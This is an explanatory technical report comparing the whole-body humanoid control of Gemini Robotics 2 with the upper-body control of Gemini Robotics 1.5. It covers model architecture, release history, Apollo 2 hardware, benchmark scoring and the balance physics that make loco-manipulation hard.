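# Whole-body humanoid control in Gemini Robotics 2, compared with upper-body control in Gemini Robotics 1.5

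## The two models and the robots they control

Gemini Robotics is a family of AI models that control robots. Google DeepMind has released several versions since March 2025. Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, controlled a humanoid robot's arms, hands, head and torso while the robot worked at a table. Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, also controls the legs.

In an example from *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), someone asks Apollo 2, a humanoid from the Texas company Apptronik, to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf." The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin. With upper-body control, which covers everything except the legs, the robot could have picked up the can, but only if someone had first stood it at the table. The rest of the task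 requires whole-body control, which coordinates the legs, torso, arms and hands so that the robot keeps its balance while it works.

### From an instruction to a movement

Gemini Robotics 1.5 and 2 are both vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output robot movements. The model card for a smaller relative, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists the model's inputs as text, images and proprioception, which means the robot's measurements of its own joint positions and posture. It lists the outputs as numerical robot actions.

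In the watering-can errand, the text is the sentence about the green bin, and the images show where the can and the shelves are. Proprioception provides the position of the robot's body, which the cameras can miss. An elbow may be out of view, for example, and a stretched arm has to move differently from a folded one even when the can looks the same. The instruction doesn't include joint angles or a command to walk, so the model has to produce both.

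As a first approximation, a VLA outputs one number at each instant for each of the robot's degrees of freedom, which are the independent ways its joints or body can move. An elbow that only bends has one degree of freedom, and a shoulder that swings forward, lifts sideways and rotates has three. A VLA can also output coarser commands, such as a target position for a hand, which other software converts into joint angles. The July announcement does not specify which kind of output Gemini Robotics 2 produces for the legs.

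Large models run more slowly than the controllers that drive a robot's motors. Many VLAs therefore output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, and the robot carries out one chunk while the model computes the next. This means the robot briefly acts on an outdated image. If a can slips in the robot's hand halfway through a chunk, the correction may have to wait for the next one.

The models learn to link pictures to movements from training examples. Developers often record these by teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer stores the camera images, joint readings and movements. The Gemini Robotics Team's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes that model's training data as a mixture of robot recordings, covering thousands of tasks, and text, images and video from the internet. Apptronik's *Welcome to Robot Park* (2026) describes a site of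 nearly 90,000 square feet in Austin where the company now gathers robot recordings. Apollo 2 robots there practise tasks from logistics, manufacturing and retail, partly under teleoperation and partly on their own, and DeepMind trains Gemini Robotics on the recordings. Similar data collection takes place at DeepMind and at two Apptronik customers, the carmaker Mercedes-Benz and the logistics company GXO.

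Recordings from one robot do not transfer directly to another, because a number that turns a wrist on one may have no counterpart on the other. Engineers call a robot's particular body, including its shape, joints, sensors and hands, its embodiment. DeepMind at first handled these differences by training a separate checkpoint, or saved set of model weights, for each robot. According to the Gemini Robotics Team, the original Gemini Robotics needed extra training to become a specialist for Apollo, and the first On-Device model needed a different checkpoint for every embodiment. Gemini Robotics 1.5 ran three quite different robots from a single checkpoint, with the help of Motion Transfer, DeepMind's training recipe for sharing skills between embodiments.

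Gemini Robotics 2 still uses a single checkpoint for different robots. *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, from humanoid.guide, reports that DeepMind used the same checkpoint on Apollo 2 with two different kinds of hand and on a pair of Franka arms, which have no legs. That checkpoint also controls Apollo 2's walking, so DeepMind did not build a separate walking model for the humanoid.

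### The model that plans and the model that moves

Each VLA in the family is paired with an embodied reasoning (ER) model, a vision-language model that plans the task, tracks progress and sends instructions to the VLA, but does not move the robot's joints. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and text as the only output. DeepMind built ER 2 on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its general-purpose models.

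The Gemini Robotics Team illustrates the division of work with a request to pack a suitcase for London. With the user's permission, the ER model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then chooses which clothes to take. It sends the VLA an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA splits this into pieces that each take a few seconds, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe. It can split those again into motions like closing the gripper, and it turns them into movement. When the ER model judges from the camera images that a step has succeeded, it sends the next instruction.

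The VLA therefore does a little planning too. The two models' roles differ mostly in timescale, with the ER model handling the order of steps over minutes and the VLA handling the next few seconds.

The ER model can also work without a Gemini VLA. A developer can give it any VLA, or a robot's own navigation software, as a tool to call (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). DeepMind tested it with a VLA on real robots, with a VLA in simulation and with a human teleoperator controlling the movement. In another demonstration, the model uses Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack by calling Spot's existing functions for navigation and arm movement. A robot can therefore walk under a Gemini planner while the manufacturer's software controls its legs. For Gemini Robotics 2, however, Parada credits the VLA itself with control of the whole humanoid.

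### Releases and access

The first Gemini Robotics and its ER partner came out in March 2025. *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) describes a VLA that was trained mainly on data from ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot, and that DeepMind could specialise for more complex bodies such as Apollo. In June, DeepMind introduced a more efficient VLA that runs on the robot's own hardware (Parada, 2025, *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*). The *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists it as available only to selected trusted testers. DeepMind released version 1.5 in September, opening the ER model to developers and limiting the VLA to selected partners (Parada, 2025, *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*).

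Gemini Robotics 2 was the newest version for just over three months. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next VLA on 10 November 2026 and promoted its dexterity, reliability and safety. The new model runs on Apollo 2 and the Franka Duo, according to *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* (Dotson, 2026). Prospective testers can join a waitlist on Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

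| Date | Release | Control of a humanoid | Who could use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 March 2025 | Gemini Robotics, Gemini Robotics-ER | Upper body, after extra training for Apollo | Partners and trusted testers |
| 24 June 2025 | Gemini Robotics On-Device | Upper body, with a separate checkpoint for Apollo | Trusted testers |
| 25 September 2025 | Gemini Robotics 1.5, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Upper body, with one checkpoint for several robots | VLA: selected partners; ER model: developers |
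| 30 July 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2, ER 2, On-Device 2 | Whole body, with Gemini Robotics 2 only | Both VLAs: early-access partners; ER model: developers |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Whole body | Testers, through a waitlist |

The July release contained three models. Gemini Robotics 2, the full-size VLA, is the only one that controls a robot's legs. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is the planner. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a small VLA for robots that must work without a network connection, and developers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data. Although it is numbered 2, Google DeepMind built it from the technology of version 1.5 and from Gemma, its family of smaller models. Google DeepMind lists robots with many degrees of freedom among the On-Device model's limitations and puts whole-body control outside the model's scope.

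Any developer can use ER 2 through Google AI Studio or the Gemini API, and Google's business customers have it in private preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The two VLAs went only to early-access partners, so outside researchers can freely examine the planner but not the model that controls walking. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports more than 100 trusted testers and names Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots as hardware partners. humanoid.guide notes that the July release included DeepMind's own percentages but no independent test results.

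### Apollo, its hands and the Franka arms

Apollo is Apptronik's humanoid. The original version is 5 feet 8 inches (173 cm) tall, weighs 160 pounds (73 kg) and can lift 55 pounds (25 kg), according to Food Logistics' *Apptronik’s Apollo Dubbed World’s Most Advanced Humanoid Robot*. Apollo 2 is nearly the same size. *Welcome, Apollo 2!*, a directory entry on humanoid.guide, lists the same height, a weight of 75 kg, a load of 25 kg and a top speed of 5 km/h, a human walking pace.

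Apptronik's *Apollo 2* emphasizes the newer robot's modular build. The same upper body comes on two legs, for spaces designed around people, or on a wheeled base, for stability in high-volume work. Only the two-legged version is relevant to whole-body control as this report uses the term. Apptronik also supplies its own software, Artemis, which it says turns high-level goals into "precise whole-body coordination", but *Apollo 2* does not explain how Artemis and Gemini Robotics share the work.

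Apptronik unveiled Apollo 2 on 30 June 2026 but says the robot had already been gathering training data for more than a year, which would mean it was in use before Gemini Robotics 1.5 came out. The technical report on 1.5 calls its humanoid only "Apollo", so it is unclear to what extent the two models ran on the same hardware. Apollo 2 is for collecting data and training models, and Apptronik's planned commercial product is Apollo 3.

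DeepMind fitted Apollo 2 with two kinds of five-fingered hand. One, SharpaWave, is from Sharpa, a company based in Singapore, and the other is from Inspire. Werner reports in *Sharpa Announces Mass Production of Human-Sized Robotic Hand* that Sharpa designed SharpaWave to match the size and range of motion of a human hand. It has 22 active degrees of freedom and, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *AI Robotmaker Sharpa Reaches Key Milestone With Mass Production* (2025), an array of touch sensors. DeepMind's July figures for picking things up with the whole body come from Apollo 2 with Inspire hands, while those for finger work, such as tying a bag or screwing in a bulb, come from SharpaWave, so the figures don't show one robot doing both.

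The choice of hands also affects how many joints the robot has. humanoid.guide lists 35 degrees of freedom for Apollo 2, with 12 in the hands. Those 12 must cover both hands, since 12 per hand would leave only 11 for the arms, legs and the rest of the body. That makes six per hand and 23 elsewhere. With a SharpaWave hand on each arm, the same robot would have 23 + 2 × 22 = 67 degrees of freedom, almost two thirds of them in the hands. This total is calculated from the listed figures, and neither manufacturer has published it, but it gives an idea of the size of the control problem even without balance.

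The Franka Duo, which Hansen and Xu call the Franka F3 Duo, is much simpler. It has two robot arms, each ending in a parallel gripper, a pair of flat fingers that open and close. Robotiq made the grippers used in the July tests. A parallel gripper has one degree of freedom, compared with SharpaWave's 22, and the arms don't have to balance.

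## What Gemini Robotics 1.5 could do with a humanoid's upper body

Gemini Robotics 1.5 did not control Apollo's legs, so it did not have to keep the robot balanced. It could only handle things within reach of where Apollo stood. DeepMind tested it on packing bags, sorting clothes, closing drawers and taking a can off a shelf.

### Where the upper body ends

The model's technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, does not define "upper body", and its model card does not list the joints the model controls. The card describes the output only as continuous numerical values representing robot actions. Google DeepMind (2026) was more specific ten months later in its announcement of Gemini Robotics 2, where it wrote that its previous models had controlled the humanoid's upper body "to achieve table-top tasks".

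The technical report uses the phrase "whole-body control" about Apollo, although the model did not move the legs and so controlled only the upper body. The report gives three reasons why a humanoid is harder to control than ALOHA or the Franka arms: whole-body control with more degrees of freedom, hands with several fingers, and a limited view of the workspace. The phrase probably refers to Apollo's torso and head, since ALOHA and the Franka robot are both just pairs of arms.

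Snapshots of one run in the report show Apollo packing objects into a white bag while the model writes a description of each movement. It describes arms moving forward or up, wrists rotating, and hands opening or closing around an object. The descriptions also include "looks slightly up" and "body turns left".

Apollo looks up by moving its head. It cannot see its whole workspace at once, so it has to move to see what it needs, which roboticists call active perception. Turning the body is less clear-cut, since a person can do that by twisting at the waist or shuffling their feet. DeepMind does not name the joint involved, but Apollo probably twists at the waist, because the descriptions include no steps or bending knees and, according to the July announcement, the earlier models did not control the legs. A waist twist would swing both arms to one side while the feet stay in place.

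### One set of weights for three robots

The first Gemini Robotics needed extra training for each new robot, but only a small amount of data for it. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the technical report on that model, reports that on tasks similar to those in the training data, the retrained versions matched or slightly beat a strong system that learns only one task at a time. The version for the two Franka arms succeeded in 63% of attempts on average.

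But they could do little beyond variations of the tasks they were trained on, so DeepMind later left them out of its comparisons on Apollo and the Franka arms.

Gemini Robotics 1.5 did not need that step because its training set already contained recordings from ALOHA, the Franka pair and the Apollo humanoid. The technical report gives no figures, but describes a large dataset for ALOHA, a moderate one for the Franka arms and scarce data for Apollo.

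The recordings also covered different tasks. Most of the ALOHA data came from tabletop tasks with little vertical movement. The Franka data included tasks in which the robot hung tools on a vertical panel behind the workbench and took them down. Reaching that panel required movements beyond ALOHA's usual range, and a model trained only on ALOHA data could not do those tasks.

Motion Transfer, the recipe for sharing skills between robots, is used with a new model architecture. According to DeepMind, Motion Transfer aligns the different robots and extracts what they have in common, so that the model forms a shared understanding of motions and their physical effects.

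To close a drawer, for example, a robot puts its hand against the knob and pushes in a straight line, whether it has two flat fingers like ALOHA or five jointed ones like Apollo. The two robots' joint angles differ, but the path of the hand and the effect on the drawer are much the same. If a model can learn the shared part from ALOHA, it needs fewer examples from Apollo.

DeepMind has not explained how the recipe is meant to achieve this alignment, so outside researchers cannot reproduce it from the report. They can only compare DeepMind's results from training the model with and without it.

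### Writing out the next movement

Gemini Robotics 1.5 can write down what it is about to do before it moves, which DeepMind calls embodied thinking. The model takes the instruction and the camera images, writes a short piece of ordinary text, and adds it to its context window, the material it uses to produce its next output. It then outputs the movement. This mode is optional, and when it is off, the model goes directly from the instruction and images to movement.

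The text can be general or very detailed. Parada presented the model in September 2025 with the example of a robot sorting laundry by color. The model first works out that white clothes belong in the white bin and all other colors in the black one. It then chooses a step, such as putting the red sweater in the black bin. The next level down is the motion itself, such as moving a sweater closer to make it easier to pick up.

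DeepMind says this helps because it splits a hard problem into two easier ones. Turning a request such as "sort my laundry by color" into short written steps mostly requires understanding language and pictures, an ability the model inherits from Gemini. Turning a step such as "move the gripper to the left" into joint movements is much easier to learn than turning the whole request into joint movements.

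In the white-bag run, each text entry gives a next step and then a description of the motion. Apollo starts by picking up a yellow tennis ball with its left hand. Once the hand has the ball, the next step changes to putting the ball in the bag, although no separate program has signaled to the model that the grasp worked.

Apollo then reaches for a purple water bottle with its right hand. The bottle slips out and lands near the left hand. The step in the next entry is to pick up the bottle with the left hand, and the left arm moves towards it.

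The run is a good demonstration of recovery from a dropped object, but it is one example that DeepMind selected, and the report does not give a figure for how often Apollo recovers from a slip. The evidence that written thinking helps the model is broader. DeepMind ran the same model with thinking on and off on a set of multi-step tasks, and it did considerably better with thinking on. People nearby can also read the text to see what the robot is about to try.

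The VLA did better on long tasks with a separate planner than with only its own written steps. DeepMind tested eight such tasks, some of which, such as sorting trash by local rules, required a web search. With thinking on, the VLA alone averaged at most 44% on a task, counting partial credit. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the planner, scores were often near 80%.

DeepMind also tried a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the planner. The total failure rate was 44.5% with that model and 22% with the ER model. Planning mistakes accounted for most of the difference, falling from 25.5% to 9%, while movement failures fell from 13% to 9%. All eight tasks used ALOHA or the Franka arms, so the report has no comparable scores for Apollo with a planner. DeepMind gave the Franka model additional training for these tasks.

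### How DeepMind tested it

The full benchmark for Gemini Robotics 1.5 had 230 tasks across the three robots. The technical report explains how DeepMind scored each kind of task on Apollo, and these scoring rules give a fairly complete picture of what the humanoid was tested on.

| What the test varied | Apollo tasks | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing, or only the appearance of the scene | 8 | Put a Rubik's cube in a white bag; take an egg from a particular slot in its box |
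| The wording of the instruction | 8 | Requests in Spanish, or full of typing errors |
| The movement the task needs | 8 | Put an unfamiliar flashlight in the bag; take a can from the top shelf of a rack |
| The whole task | 12, shared with the other robots | Hang a hat on a hook; stamp a sheet of paper |
| The robot that supplied the training examples | 7 | Close a drawer; push a door aside; wipe a pear with a towel |
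| The number of steps | 14 | Sort clothes into two boxes by color; pack five gifts |

For every comparison in the report, DeepMind alternated between the models on the same real robot and workstation. This keeps the comparison fair because a slight camera shift or a joint starting to wear during the day affects all the models.

Development relied much more on simulation, with over 90% of test episodes run in MuJoCo, an open-source physics simulator. DeepMind compared simulated and real tests and found that competing versions of the model ranked in the same order in both, so simulation is enough for deciding which version to keep. A robot's success rate may still differ between the two, and DeepMind considers real tests necessary for judging a model's quality.

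The main results are progress scores from 0 to 1, which give partial credit for how far an attempt got. For the egg task, Apollo earned 0.33 for touching the egg with the correct hand, 0.67 for picking it up and 1 for placing it in the tray. In "pack all the gifts", each of the five gifts was worth 0.2. Order counted when the instruction specified one, so a robot that put both the stress ball and the gummy bears in the bag, but in the wrong order, got only 0.3.

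Partial credit makes it easier to tell two mediocre models apart, but a robot could average 0.5 on some tasks without succeeding once. When the task was to put a Rubik's cube in the bag, Apollo got 0.5 for picking up the cube without bagging it, and also 0.5 for bagging the wrong object.

The scale also varies by task. Just touching the correct head of lettuce with the right hand earned 0.75. DeepMind therefore also published success rates, which count only attempts that completed the whole task.

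### Results on Apollo

Gemini Robotics 1.5 did significantly better on Apollo than Gemini Robotics On-Device, the small VLA from June 2025. It scored higher in all four kinds of generalization that DeepMind measured: changes to the scene, the instruction, the movement and the whole task. The technical report shows the scores in bar charts but doesn't give the numbers in its text.

The comparison was lopsided, as DeepMind acknowledges. The On-Device model was older, was trained on less data, and used a separate checkpoint for each robot. The newer model did better on Apollo, but the result doesn't show which of the many differences made it better.

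DeepMind's product page for the model, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, lists progress scores of 0.83 for familiar tasks, 0.81 for changed scenes, 0.76 for changed instructions, 0.70 for new tasks and 0.54 for changed movements. The page does not name the robot, but the scores are almost certainly ALOHA's, because they appear next to scores for the original Gemini Robotics, and the technical report makes that three-way comparison only on ALOHA. They are therefore not evidence of how well the model controlled a humanoid. Even on the simpler robot, the model was clearly weakest at adapting its movements.

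The report's other observations about Apollo are qualitative. The robot grasped objects that were not in its training data and put them into containers that were also new to it. It used different grips for different objects without a programmed rule for choosing between them. It also worked on surfaces at heights it had not encountered in training, which shows that an upper body alone can cope with some variation in height, as long as the surface stays within reach.

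Apollo had five-fingered hands, but most of its tasks involved picking something up and putting it somewhere else, and few required the fingers to do more than hold the object. The Franka arms did tasks that needed more dexterity, including plugging in network cables and fitting belts onto pulleys. DeepMind acknowledged that 1.5 was no more dexterous than the previous generation.

The more surprising results came from tasks that Apollo had never practised. DeepMind chose seven tasks that required skills, such as opening a wardrobe, that were in the ALOHA recordings but not in the humanoid's.

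A model trained on data from only one robot did poorly on these tests. Gemini Robotics 1.5 did much better, and Parada reports that tasks demonstrated only on ALOHA 2 in training also worked on Apollo. DeepMind published success rates for this test alongside the progress scores to show that the robots finished such tasks rather than just starting them. The standard for finishing was sometimes generous, as Apollo got a full score for pushing the door or closing the drawer halfway.

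### The shortage of humanoid data

To find out where the improvement came from, DeepMind trained reduced versions of the model. One learned only from recordings of the robot under test, and another learned from recordings of all three robots but without Motion Transfer. Comparing these with the full model separates the effect of the extra data from that of Motion Transfer.

According to the technical report, the effects of adding other robots' data and of using Motion Transfer differed by robot. ALOHA already had plenty of recordings, and data from the other robots did little for it until Motion Transfer made that data more useful. The Franka arms had a moderate amount of their own data and benefited from both. For Apollo, which had the least data, the recordings from other robots gave the greatest boost, and Motion Transfer had a less pronounced effect.

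These results come from tests of skills that only another robot had practised, so some gain from adding that robot's data is unsurprising. The differences between the robots' results are more informative. DeepMind suggests that Motion Transfer may align robots less well when their bodies are very different, and Apollo differs much more from the other two than they do from each other.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. Apollo was both the most unusual robot and the one with the fewest recordings, and either could have weakened the effect. Motion Transfer has to relate Apollo's movements to those of the other robots, which is harder with few examples of how Apollo moves. A test with equal amounts of data for all three robots would help to separate the two causes.

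The difference in bodies was a bigger problem for a model that was supposed to walk than these results suggest, because ALOHA and the Franka arms have no legs. A humanoid can learn from their recordings how to close a drawer, but not how to step towards it or crouch in front of it. Examples of those movements had to come from somewhere else, and DeepMind had fewer recordings of humanoids than of either of the other robots.

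The report names video as one possible way around the shortage. As of September 2025, DeepMind planned to make more use of videos of people and synthetic videos in future work. It had designed the architecture of 1.5 to learn from video without any record of the robot commands behind the movement. Videos of people can show walking and crouching, which are missing from data collected on Franka arms.

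### What stayed out of reach

Because the model did not control Apollo's legs, the robot could only handle objects that its arms could reach from one standing position. When a person of Apollo's height stands upright with both arms hanging down, their fingertips are roughly 65 cm above the floor. If Apollo has similar proportions, an object on the floor or on a low shelf is well below its hands. Leaning forward from the waist could lower them somewhat, but the robot would need to bend its hips and knees to reach the floor. None of the Apollo tasks in the report's scoring tables involves picking something up from the floor.

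The limit applied sideways and forwards too. For Apollo to sort clothes into two boxes, someone had to put the clothes and both boxes close to the robot. Separate navigation software could in principle have walked Apollo between tables from one task to the next, but the VLA still could not have taken half a step to the left during a grasp to reach an object that was slightly too far away.

In the white-bag run, the water bottle slipped from Apollo's right hand and happened to land near the left one. If it had rolled off the table, the model might well have correctly written that the next step was to pick the bottle up from the floor, but it did not control the joints Apollo would have needed to reach down there.

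## Why adding legs makes manipulation harder

A humanoid needs its hips and knees both to reach a bottle on the floor and to stay upright. ALOHA and the Franka arms don't have this conflict, because their bases stay put however far the arms stretch. When a humanoid stretches out an arm, part of its weight moves with the arm, and the rest of the body has to compensate to keep the robot balanced.

### Whole-body control and loco-manipulation

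*Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) defines loco-manipulation as moving oneself and handling an object at the same time, as when someone carries a tray across a room. In a broader sense, the term includes changes of posture, such as crouching to reach a low shelf without moving the feet. Whole-body control is a way of doing such tasks in which the legs and hands work together.

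The same literature also uses "whole-body" in another sense. For Gu and colleagues, whole-body manipulation means handling things with any part of the body, as when a person holds a door open with a hip. In *Whole-Body Dexterity* (Mc Gartoll, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid tucks a box under one arm, carries it from a shelf to a table and puts it down. Whole-body control does not require this kind of contact, and the robot might touch the object only with its fingers.

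Upper-body manipulation on a standing humanoid is a simpler problem than whole-body control. According to Gu and colleagues, the legs stay still in most table-top manipulation and only have to resist forces from the upper body. Apollo worked much like this under Gemini Robotics 1.5.

A robot can also walk to a spot, stop, and only then use its hands. Engineers can build this from two separate controllers. *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control* (2026) classes such systems as control without whole-body consideration. The snack-fetching demonstration with Spot seems to belong in this category. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes one halfway case, a legged robot that places its hand accurately only while standing still and uses a separate module for walking.

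Stopping before reaching works when the object is at a convenient height and the floor in front of it is clear. It fails when the robot has to lower its hips or move a foot during the reach to get its hand to the object.

Walking or dancing with empty hands is difficult in a different way from handling objects. Gu and colleagues report that engineers have largely mastered walking on flat ground and have moved on to jumps and backflips. But a 3 cm error in a hand's position can go unnoticed in a dance, and the same error may knock over a bottle the robot is trying to grasp. A robot with empty hands also doesn't have to deal with the weight of an object or the force of pushing against one.

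Whole-body control is clearest when a robot moves its feet or hips to get its hand into position. In *HumanoidUMI* (2026), a G1 humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree stays upright to grasp a piece of waste, then moves its feet and lowers its body to dispose of it under a table.

Apollo 2's errand with the watering can involves some of these difficulties, since the robot carries the can for a few steps and the bin is on the bottom shelf. However, Parada describes the walking, grasping and placing in sequence, so the description does not establish that Apollo moved its feet while reaching.

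### Why a standing robot tips over

A robot's centre of mass is the average position of its mass, calculated by multiplying the mass of each part by its position, adding the results, and dividing by the total mass (Tedrake, 2024, *Underactuated Robotics*). For balance, gravity acts as if all the robot's mass were concentrated at that point.

The floor pushes up on the soles of the robot's feet, and the average position of this push is called the centre of pressure. While the robot stands still on level ground, the centre of pressure is directly below the centre of mass, and the floor's push cancels the robot's weight.

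Feet can push on the floor but cannot pull on it, so the centre of pressure has to stay within the support polygon. This is the area that a rubber band stretched around both footprints would enclose.

When the robot slowly leans forward, the pressure under its feet shifts toward the toes to stay beneath its centre of mass. The pressure can't move past the front edge of the feet, so if the centre of mass does, gravity pulls down in front of the last point where the floor can push up. The heels then lift and the robot tips over. Bolts prevent this on an industrial arm by pulling down on the back of its base, but the robot's feet aren't fastened to the floor.

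Humanoids have little room for error because they have a smaller support area and a higher centre of mass than four-legged robots. Gu and colleagues say this is why early systems controlled walking and handling separately.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and round. Take a 70 kg robot whose centre of mass starts 15 cm behind the front edge of its feet. It moves 8 kg of arms forward by 0.4 m and holds a 3 kg object 0.6 m in front of the starting point. Robot and object together have a mass of 73 kg, so their shared centre of mass moves forward by

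(8 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6) / 73 = (3.2 + 1.8) / 73 ≈ 0.07 m, or 7 cm.

The robot is still stable because its centre of mass is 8 cm behind its toes. To reach further, it bends its 30 kg torso forward by 0.3 m, which moves the centre of mass forward by another 30 × 0.3 / 73, or about 12 cm. The centre of mass is now 19 cm forward, 4 cm beyond the toes, so the robot will tip. The example ignores that a real bend would also carry the arms and the object further out, shifting the centre of mass even more.

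The robot therefore has to move its hips back. If the hips move back 10 cm and about 60 kg of the robot and object moves with them, the centre of mass moves back by 10 × 60 / 73, or about 8 cm.

| Movement | Mass × distance (kg·m) | Shift of the centre of mass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arms forward by 0.4 m | 3.2 | 4.4 cm forward |
| Object held 0.6 m out | 1.8 | 2.5 cm forward |
| Torso forward by 0.3 m | 9.0 | 12.3 cm forward |
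| Hips back by 0.1 m | −6.0 | 8.2 cm back |
| Total | 8.0 | 11.0 cm forward |

The centre of mass is over the feet again, but the hand has also moved back by 10 cm. The robot can stretch its arm further, which moves weight forward again, or step closer. Either way, it has to set the positions of its hand, hips and feet together.

A heavier object makes the problem much worse. If this imaginary robot held 25 kg, Apollo's rated load, at the same distance, the object alone would move the shared centre of mass by about 16 cm (25 × 0.6 / 95 = 0.16 m). The shift also happens quickly, because the table carries the weight until the robot lifts the object.

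### When the robot is moving

The support-polygon rule is only useful for slow movement, as the handbook chapter *Modeling and Control of Legged Robots* explains. A robot whose centre of mass is above its feet can still fall if it is moving forward too fast to stop.

Engineers allow for this by combining position and speed into the capture point. In a simplified model, with the centre of mass at a constant height above flat ground, the formula is:

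capture point = position + speed × √(height / gravity).

If the capture point lies inside the support polygon, the robot can stop without taking a step. For a centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, the square root is about 0.3 seconds, so moving forward at 0.3 m per second has the same effect as leaning another 9 cm. The robot in the worked example had its centre of mass 11 cm forward and its toes at 15 cm. At that speed its capture point would be at 20 cm, so pressing on its toes would not stop it.

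Until the end of the 1970s, legged robots walked slowly and always kept their centre of mass above their feet. Modern robots can let their centre of mass move outside the support area during a stride, which would count as the start of a fall under the older rule, and catch themselves with the next step.

The handbook chapter gives two ways for a robot to recover when its centre of mass leaves the support polygon. It can swing part of its body, or take a step to move the polygon. Both are awkward for a robot handling an object, because it cannot freely swing an arm that is holding a full watering can, and a step changes the distance between its hand and the shelf.

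Moving slowly avoids some of this difficulty. Parada acknowledges that DeepMind's robots still need to get faster, but she does not say whether balance limits their speed.

### How the legs disturb the hands and cameras

A humanoid's shoulders move whenever its ankles, knees or hips do, whereas the shoulder of an arm mounted on a workbench stays fixed. If a robot's whole body tilts by one degree at the ankles, a hand 1 m above the floor moves by almost 2 cm, and a camera at 1.5 m moves by 2.6 cm.

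The robot also has to estimate where its body is, because its base moves, unlike that of a fixed arm. Devaraj, Xie and Correll (2026), in *Leaning Over to Reach Far-Away Objects*, tested this on an H1-2, a larger Unitree humanoid, while it stood in place. When the robot used only joint readings and a motion sensor, its estimate of its horizontal position drifted by 267 mm a minute. The drift fell to 4 mm a minute when its head camera could also use four printed markers as a fixed reference.

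Most recent humanoids have a whole-body controller, a fast low-level program that turns coarse movement targets into joint commands and keeps the robot upright. It may have to change a movement to prevent a fall. *HWAM* (Yang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the controller adjusts the trunk to keep the robot balanced when a model commands a trunk movement and an arm extension together. The hand then follows a different path from the commanded one. In the paper's data, the gap between commanded and measured joint positions was larger for mobile humanoid work than for stationary two-armed work, even under steady conditions.

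A grasp within the arm's reach may therefore still fail on a standing robot. *HuG* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) generated simulated grasps that the G1's joints could reach, then had the robot's whole-body controller carry them out. It rejected 73% of them because the robot could not stay stable or its hand strayed too far from the target. A planner that checked only whether the arm could reach would have accepted those grasps. The figure depends on that robot and controller, and a better controller would presumably fail on fewer.

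Peng and colleagues point out that what a humanoid can see through a camera on its body depends on its posture. Turning its head may not be enough to see an object behind a box, so the robot may have to lean or lower its torso. That movement can upset its balance before its hand starts to move.

Forces at the hand also reach the feet. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 70 kg robot pushes a stiff drawer at a height of 1 m with a force of 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg bag. The drawer pushes back equally hard. To stay balanced without moving its body, the robot has to shift the centre of pressure under its feet about 7 cm toward its heels (50 × 1 / (70 × 9.8)). If the drawer suddenly comes unstuck, the force disappears, and a robot that was leaning into the push is left off balance. According to *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control*,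 most work on loco-manipulation tracks the position of the hand and the speed of the body without considering how such contact forces interact.

### Why a large model is too slow to keep the balance

A small imbalance grows exponentially if the robot does not correct it. With the centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, the distance between the capture point and the centre of pressure doubles about every 0.2 seconds.

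*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that large VLAs run only a few times a second. It lists a delay of about 250 milliseconds from input to action for the first Gemini Robotics. In that time, the imbalance would grow to about 2.3 times its original size. The July announcement doesn't give the delay for Gemini Robotics 2.

The first Gemini Robotics used action chunks to control its robot at an effective 50 hertz. But if someone bumps into the robot halfway through a chunk, the remaining commands are outdated, and sending them quickly does not help.

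Devaraj and colleagues found signs that whole-body control depends heavily on how quickly the controller can replan. Their controller simulated possible movements of the whole body and revised its plan 34 times a second on a laptop. When it ran on a desktop computer at only about 22 revisions a second, the robot failed more often in preliminary tests. Even that slower rate is several times faster than a typical large VLA runs.

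Developers can leave fast corrections to a whole-body controller, but Kadam and Parsa argue that dividing the work this way is harder on a humanoid than on an arm with a fixed base. The controller has to maintain balance while the legs, waist and arms all move. It also has more joints to coordinate. *Physical AI* (2026) counts 29 on the G1 without its hands, 12 of them in the legs. *HuGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that models for robot arms do not transfer directly to humanoids because humanoids have a large number of possible movements and complicated dynamics.

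### Picking up from a table, a shelf and the floor

A humanoid can reach an object near the edge of a table with its arms alone, but it also has to move its torso to reach one further back. *HERO* (2026) estimates that letting a humanoid's waist joints move increased the space its two hands could reach from 0.25 to 0.52 cubic metres, because bending and twisting moved the shoulders. The model does not necessarily have to control the legs for the robot to use its waist, but as the worked example shows, a deep enough bend takes the centre of mass past the toes unless the hips move back.

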